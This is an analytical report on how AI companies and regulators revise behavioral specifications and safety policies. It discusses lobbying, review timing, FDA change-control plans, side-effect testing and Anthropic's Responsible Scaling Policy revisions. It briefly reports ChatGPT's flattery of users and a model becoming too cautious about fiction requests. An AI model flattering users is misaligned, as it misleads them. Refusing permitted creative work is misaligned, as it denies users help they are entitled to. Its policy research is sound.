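Companies are spending more to influence AI policy. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

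Election spending is larger still. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors to groups active in the 2026 midterms. The center campaigns for limits on money in politics. The effect of this spending is hard to establish because disclosures list broad subjects and don't connect a payment to a sentence in a code. The companies also don't all want the same thing. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, on issues that included AI safety standards.

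Consultation responses relate more directly to the text being revised. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did in comments of similar length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This weakens the theory that companies get their way by overwhelming officials with technical material, at least in public comments. Companies may still have influence, because they can also meet officials privately.

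Agencies often acknowledge comments without acting on them. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love attributes this to agencies wanting a record they can defend in court. Other research in their review finds that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, so it remains unsettled how much comments matter.

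Ordinary people seem to have less effect. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared AI consultations in Australia, the United States and Colombia, which drew 510, 326 and 73 responses. Individuals sent 74% of the American responses. They concluded that officials in all three countries did not appear responsive to what they heard. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023) analyzed 505 responses to the EU's 2020 consultation on AI, but it measured only what organizations wanted, so it doesn't show who had influence.

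Broader studies of industry influence have a similar limit. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues) identifies 249 instances of 27 methods of influence in 100 news articles, but doesn't claim to measure how much influence the industry has. Of the 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), 15 named agenda-setting as a channel of influence and 13 named advocacy. If companies mainly influence which subjects officials take up, comparing comments with final rules will miss most of their influence.

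### Do incidents drive tightening?

New capabilities best explain ten of the 19 changes that only tightened a code. Incidents were the main trigger in only three cases, and they led to tightening in all three.

An incident is more likely to change a code when it exposes a gap in the wording, as users' delusions did for OpenAI's Model Spec. ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 is the best counterexample to the idea that incidents lead to revisions, because OpenAI already had a rule against flattery and had little reason to write another. The bank guidance didn't change after JPMorgan's trading loss in 2012 for much the same reason.

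### Does politics drive loosening?

Three of the four changes that followed a change of government loosened a code, and the fourth, NSPM-11, removed some limits on the military but added demands on suppliers. All four came from President Trump's second administration, so they are mostly evidence of that administration's preferences rather than of politics in general.

Politics doesn't always loosen the rules. The best example is President Biden's 2024 framework on national security AI, a political document that added prohibitions. Rules can also loosen without politics. OpenAI and Meta both relaxed their military rules while Biden was president.

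### Do new capabilities mostly add supplements?

Public and professional bodies often respond to new capabilities by adding a supplement, while AI companies change the main document. New capabilities were the main trigger for eight changes by public and professional bodies. Four were clearly supplements, or six counting the policies that AMA delegates adopted in 2024 and 2026. The companies made eight such changes, all by editing or replacing the main document. The difference probably comes from procedure, because a company can rewrite its main text without anyone else's agreement.

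OpenAI's August 2026 revision of the Model Spec is the strongest counterexample, because the company deleted outdated guidance that better models had made unnecessary. The revision also added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

### Does lobbying show more in what is dropped?

The SEC's withdrawn proposal on predictive technology supports this claim well, because industry opposition helped stop the rule and produced no new wording. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI may be another case. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part in drafting it, but Nemitz and Oueslati argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the European Commission gave a few American companies privileged access near the end. Birhane and colleagues say that successive drafts weakened the code until protections for human rights became optional. All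 of these writers are critics of the industry, and the drafts are better evidence that the code was weakened than of who caused it.

The FDA's 2026 guidance is a counterexample, because industry influence appears there as an added exception, which allows much of what a trade group had requested. Whether lobbying leads to deletions or additions may depend on whether the rule is already in force. Opponents only need to stop a proposed rule, but they may need someone to write an exemption to an existing one.

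## How can a specification be kept current as models advance?

A company can keep its behavioral specification reasonably current by reviewing the text whenever a model gains an important new ability and testing each revision before release. Regular scheduled reviews are also useful in case the company overlooks such a change. The harder problem is that making the text easy to update also makes it easy to weaken, and Anthropic's revisions of its main safety policy are good evidence of this.

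### How much changes between reviews?

If a measure of AI ability doubles every d months and a company reviews its specification every T months, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) between reviews. If the measure doubles every four months and reviews are yearly, it doubles three times between reviews and grows eightfold.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a well-known measure of this kind. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. METR originally found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). By October 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was about 129 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

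| Time between reviews | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 129 days |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 7 months, the median for behavioral specifications | 2 times | 3.1 times |
| A year | 3.3 times | 7.1 times |
| 122 months, the gap between the 2012 and 2023 versions of Directive 3000.09 | About 180,000 times | About 470 million times |

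The last row applies the recent growth rate to a wait as long as the one between 2012 and 2023. It doesn't describe what happened in those years, because METR's data start in 2019. At that rate, a model that began with one-minute tasks would end with tasks that take an expert almost 900 years, which mostly shows that the formula shouldn't be extended over a decade. The annual review that NSPM-11 now requires for the directive is much more sensible, but the horizon would still grow about sevenfold between reviews. To keep the growth below a doubling, officials would have to review the text about every four months.

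These figures are rough. METR's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 104 to 158 days, so the annual growth factor could be anywhere from 5 to 11. The result also depends on the starting date. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* argues that the trend from 2024 on is about tenfold a year, and predicts that it will slow. METR's tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

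The calculation also ignores what the specification covers, so a sevenfold increase in the time horizon doesn't make it seven times more out of date. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon stayed in use through a decade of progress because it depends on what the operator does. But OpenAI needed new rules as soon as ChatGPT could operate a browser, however long its tasks were. Some gaps have little to do with ability. OpenAI had to catch up after people started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

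### Choosing when to review

Scheduled reviews are simple and make it harder for a busy company to keep postponing the work. But a short interval can lower the quality of the work, as Anthropic learned from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which describes how it manages catastrophic risks from its models. The first version, from September 2023, required tests of models' dangerous abilities every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted on its public updates page that it had finished one round three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. That is a fair reason, but at the recent pace the time horizon grows about 2.7 times in six months, compared with 1.6 times in three.

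A company can instead review its text when a model passes a capability test. This ties the review to the advances that make the text obsolete, but the threshold can be hard to define. In February 2026 Anthropic set one at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, so in April Anthropic specified the rate of progress. In July it changed the definition again, so that the threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down enough to leave the overall pace unchanged.

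On November 10 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, but together they would be confusing as a warning.

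The test that starts a review of a specification can be much cruder than the one that decides whether a model is safe to release. If a false alarm only leads to a few unnecessary meetings, the company can set the threshold low. It could review the text whenever a model gets a new tool, a longer memory or control of a machine, without first measuring how well the model uses it.

Incident reports reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but only after something has gone wrong. Someone also has to check whether the specification's wording was at fault before editing it, because the cause may be the training, as it was with ChatGPT's flattery.

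An expiry date puts more pressure on a rule's owner than a scheduled review does, because the rule lapses if the owner does nothing. The AMA's ten-year limit on House policies works this way. For a behavioral specification, though, letting a rule lapse could be worse than keeping an outdated one, especially if the rule protects children. It would be better to keep the old text in force and require the company to announce that the review is overdue.

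### What to fix, whom to ask and what to record

A company can also divide its text into a stable core and guidance that staff can change quickly, as Singapore's financial regulator did. In a specification, the core might contain the order of authority and the absolute prohibitions, while the guidance might cover, for example, how an agent should handle a shopping site. This division risks moving important promises into the part that is easy to change. In February 2026 Anthropic put many of its safety plans into a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as "not hard commitments". Someone who tracks only Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would miss changes to those goals.

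Public consultation can expose mistakes and objections that staff have missed, but it takes time. Singapore's regulator took about 11 months to finalize its draft guidelines. At the recent pace, METR's time horizon would grow about sixfold in that time. A company could consult on the core of its specification before changing it, and invite comments on the guidance after publishing it. Microsoft's decision to publish its draft code before training on it is a good example to follow for the core.

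Changelogs that give reasons take little effort to write, and Anthropic's are better than most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* ends with a dated list of changes, usually with an explanation. The company's update page also has redlines, which mark every altered word, for four of the versions up to May 2026, but not for version 3.0, the most important revision. That version was a complete rewrite, so a redline would be hard to read, but a table matching each old promise to its replacement would have been very useful.

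Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves former goals with their original wording, target date and outcome. One goal from February 2026 was to develop an internal method of attacking its biological and chemical weapons filters as effectively as bug bounty participants do. The page lists the goal as completed in October, almost three months early. An archive of retired rules in the same format would let readers of a specification see why a rule was removed.

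### Approving changes in advance

The maker of an FDA-authorized medical device normally needs the agency's permission again before making a significant change. That rule is a poor fit for software that the maker wants to retrain regularly, so Congress allowed predetermined change control plans in December 2022. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the FDA authorizes the planned changes along with the original device, and the maker can then make them without a new application.

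Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* summarizes the three parts of a plan: the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. Suppose a company sells software that warns nurses when a patient is deteriorating. It catches 90% of cases, but 40% of its alarms are false. The company expects to reduce the false alarms by retraining the model on data from more hospitals.

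1. In the description of modifications, the company says that it will retrain the model once a year, using the same kinds of measurements for the same kinds of patients.
2. In the protocol, it explains how it will collect the data and keep the test patients separate from the training patients. It also sets the standard: the new model must still catch at least 90% of cases, with fewer false alarms. And it says how it will install the update and tell users about it.
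3. In the impact assessment, it considers what could go wrong. The model might improve at the new hospitals and get worse at the old ones, for example, so the company promises to test them separately.

The company can release the retrained model if it catches 91% of cases and only 30% of its alarms are false, but not if it catches 88% of cases. If the engineers discover that the model can predict deterioration an hour in advance, the company needs to go back to the FDA before selling that feature, because the plan doesn't cover it. The company generally needs to go back to the FDA to change the plan itself, too, because otherwise it could turn a failed test into a pass by lowering the standard.

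The FDA finished its guidance on these plans in December 2024, and its website lists an August 2025 version of *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Baumhardt (2025) found in *Small Change* that the 2024 text was close to the draft. The most noteworthy difference was in the title, where the draft had named only machine learning and the FDA widened the scope to all AI-enabled software.

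An AI company could borrow much of this. For example, OpenAI might announce that it will train its bill-paying agent to ask fewer questions about routine bills, as long as the agent still asks about at least 99% of changed bank details and does no worse on a fixed set of safety tests. Outsiders would know the standard before they saw the result, so OpenAI couldn't choose a flattering standard afterward.

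But when the warning software changes, the standard stays the same, whereas revising a specification changes the standard. Change control plans are therefore better suited to retraining a model under an existing specification than to rewriting the specification. They also work best when there is a correct answer, as there is to whether a patient deteriorated. People can disagree about whether a chatbot gave a grieving user too much comfort.

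A medical device also has a defined use, so its maker has some idea of where to look for side effects, whereas a general-purpose model has millions of uses. Above all, the FDA doesn't sell the device whose plan it approves. If an AI company wrote and approved its own plan, the plan would be more transparent than an unannounced change but would lack that independent check. And no plan can include a change that nobody foresaw. OpenAI could hardly have approved its rules on emotional reliance in advance, since it hadn't expected so many people to rely on ChatGPT in that way.

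### Testing for side effects

Suppose OpenAI makes its rule on delusions stricter. The model should become more careful with someone who thinks the neighbors are sending coded messages, but it should still help a novelist write a paranoid character and answer a student's questions about schizophrenia. Before retraining, staff can write test conversations of each kind and record the current model's responses. They then give the same conversations to the retrained model, with the same graders and instructions.

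Suppose the revision shouldn't affect 1,000 of the conversations, and the old model passes 950 of them and the new one 930. Because both models were tested on the same conversations, the staff can count the ones whose result changed. If 40 went from pass to fail and 20 from fail to pass, chance would produce such an imbalance only about 1% of the time. If the models had been tested on separate sets of conversations, a gap as large as the one between 950 and 930 would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and the staff might dismiss it. The staff can also read the 40 new failures. If 30 of them involve fiction, the training has probably made the model too cautious about such requests.

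Models don't always give the same answer twice, so it helps to run each conversation several times. The staff should use the old wording to grade conversations the revision shouldn't affect, to find out whether the model's behavior has changed there. They should also keep these tests out of the training data, because the model may otherwise learn the answers without keeping the behavior.

These tests detect only the problems somebody thought to include. For example, a set of tests about medical advice or coding could easily have missed ChatGPT's flattery. A partial remedy is to give both models a large random sample of ordinary requests and have people read the pairs of answers that differ most, without deciding in advance what kind of difference matters.

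### Finding gaps and contradictions

A company can look for weaknesses in the specification as well as in the model. The stress test by Zhang and colleagues, which forced models to choose between two values, is based on the idea that models trained on the same specification should answer alike if the text settles the question. When they disagree, either the training failed or the text didn't settle the question.

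To tell whether a problem lies in the specification or in the training, the company can give several judges, human or AI, the specification and the competing answers, and ask each judge which answer is right and which passage supports it. If they all choose the same answer and cite the same passage, the company probably needs to change the training. If they cite conflicting passages, someone has to decide which passage takes priority.

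Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to be hard, so models should disagree much less often in everyday use. Comparing models also can't reveal a mistake that they all make. *SpecEval* has a similar limitation, because it uses one of a company's models to judge another by the company's own rules, and the judge may share the other model's misreading. Complaints from real users can usefully supplement both methods.

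Resolving one contradiction can create another. If a company ranks preventing harm above assuming good intentions, its model may start refusing to answer a security expert who asks about a software flaw. So the company should rerun the tests after each fix.

### Eight revisions and a dropped promise

The main objection to making revision easy is that companies will use it to escape rules that become inconvenient. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is a good test because the company had presented its central promise so strongly. As late as May 2025, the document described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original version, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training"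 if its safety work fell behind.

Anthropic reissued the policy in October 2024, revised it twice in 2025, rewrote it as version 3.0 in February 2026, and revised it four more times by July. Version 3.0 dropped the implied promise to pause.

| Version | Date | Some of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Longer interval between tests; less prescriptive safeguards; new threshold for AI research |
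| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | More insiders excluded from a security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No implied promise to pause; new risk reports and safety roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer research threshold; explicit freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | More power for the company's trust over outside reviews |
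| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Fewer staff guaranteed the full risk reports; public notice of redactions |

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite in a post about version 3.0. It wrote that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer use those tests to prove that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The company added that governments had done little, and that it might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements alone. The research organization RAND had described one such level of security as "currently not possible".

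Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one careful developer stopped while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of others from what it recommended for the whole industry. According to Firstpost, Anthropic gave Business Insider a blunter explanation, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

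Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. But he conceded that people could easily think the company had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Critics thought this conceded too little. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and argued that a promise to pause means little if the company can change it at any time. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that a completely new kind of policy was always likely to change dramatically, and that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to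 whom. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believed Anthropic had broken its commitments.

Williams and Freund are more favorable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They started out rather negative but concluded that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and weakened only its commitments about future ones. The old rules also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

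Anthropic's point about ambiguous thresholds is convincing, and its later trouble with the research threshold supports it. Its argument about competitors is a weaker justification for changing course. In 2023, competition was the most predictable obstacle to a voluntary pause, and a company that would stop only if its rivals did should have said so prominently. Anthropic also weakened the promise well before dropping it. The first version had an exception for an "extreme emergency" in a footnote, and the second widened it to cover a competitor that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

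Some smaller changes got much less attention. In May 2025, eight days before activating its next security standard, Anthropic narrowed the threats that the standard had to stop. It excluded all sophisticated insiders, not just those working for a foreign state. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, not a few employees stealing the model. That may be right, but a company should expect suspicion when it relaxes a standard just before having to meet it. Williams and Freund also found that version 3.0 removed radiological and nuclear risks without explanation.

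Not every revision weakened the policy, and its text does not fully predict what Anthropic does. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, so that its safety and security measures could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still opposed a general pause in AI development, but described voluntary steps that Anthropic hoped to formalize over time. Until it formalizes them, Anthropic can end these steps whenever it chooses.

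### Making it harder to loosen a rule

A notice period would give people time to object before a company trains a model on a changed rule, though it wouldn't prevent a bad change. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lets the company publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect, while OpenAI gave about 30 days' notice of its latest usage policy. A company could adopt urgent restrictions immediately but wait a month before relaxing a rule.

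Someone then has to decide which changes loosen the text, and the company is poorly placed to do this. Zhu found that developers' own accounts missed most of the changes that weakened their safety frameworks. An outside reviewer could compare the two versions clause by clause and publish a list of the changes that loosen the text, including promises moved to another document. The reviewer should also see the test results, because a small change in wording can have a large effect on a model.

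Anthropic's rules for reviewing its risk reports would be a good starting point. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and they have 30 days to publish their comments. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board and has no financial stake in the company, must approve the reviewers. But these reviews cover the reports, not changes to the policy. They are mandatory only if a report has significant redactions and covers a model that crosses the research threshold, or if the trust requests a review. The threshold may not count as crossed if Anthropic has met it only on the basis of expected progress. So Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself seems fair.

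A company could also require more agreement to loosen a rule than to tighten it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the RSP currently propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, whether they loosen or tighten the policy. Anthropic could require the trust's consent for changes that loosen it. The AMA already makes its ethical Principles harder to amend than its other policies.

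A higher bar for loosening rules may lead managers to write weaker ones, or none, because they know they can't easily undo them. It could also preserve bad rules, since deleting an instruction that better models no longer need may look like loosening. It would make more sense to reserve the higher bar for a short list, such as absolute prohibitions, human oversight and protections for children, and let staff edit the rest quickly. Even then, the board that created the bar could remove it. For outsiders to rely on it, it needs to be in a document the company can't change alone, such as a contract or a statute.
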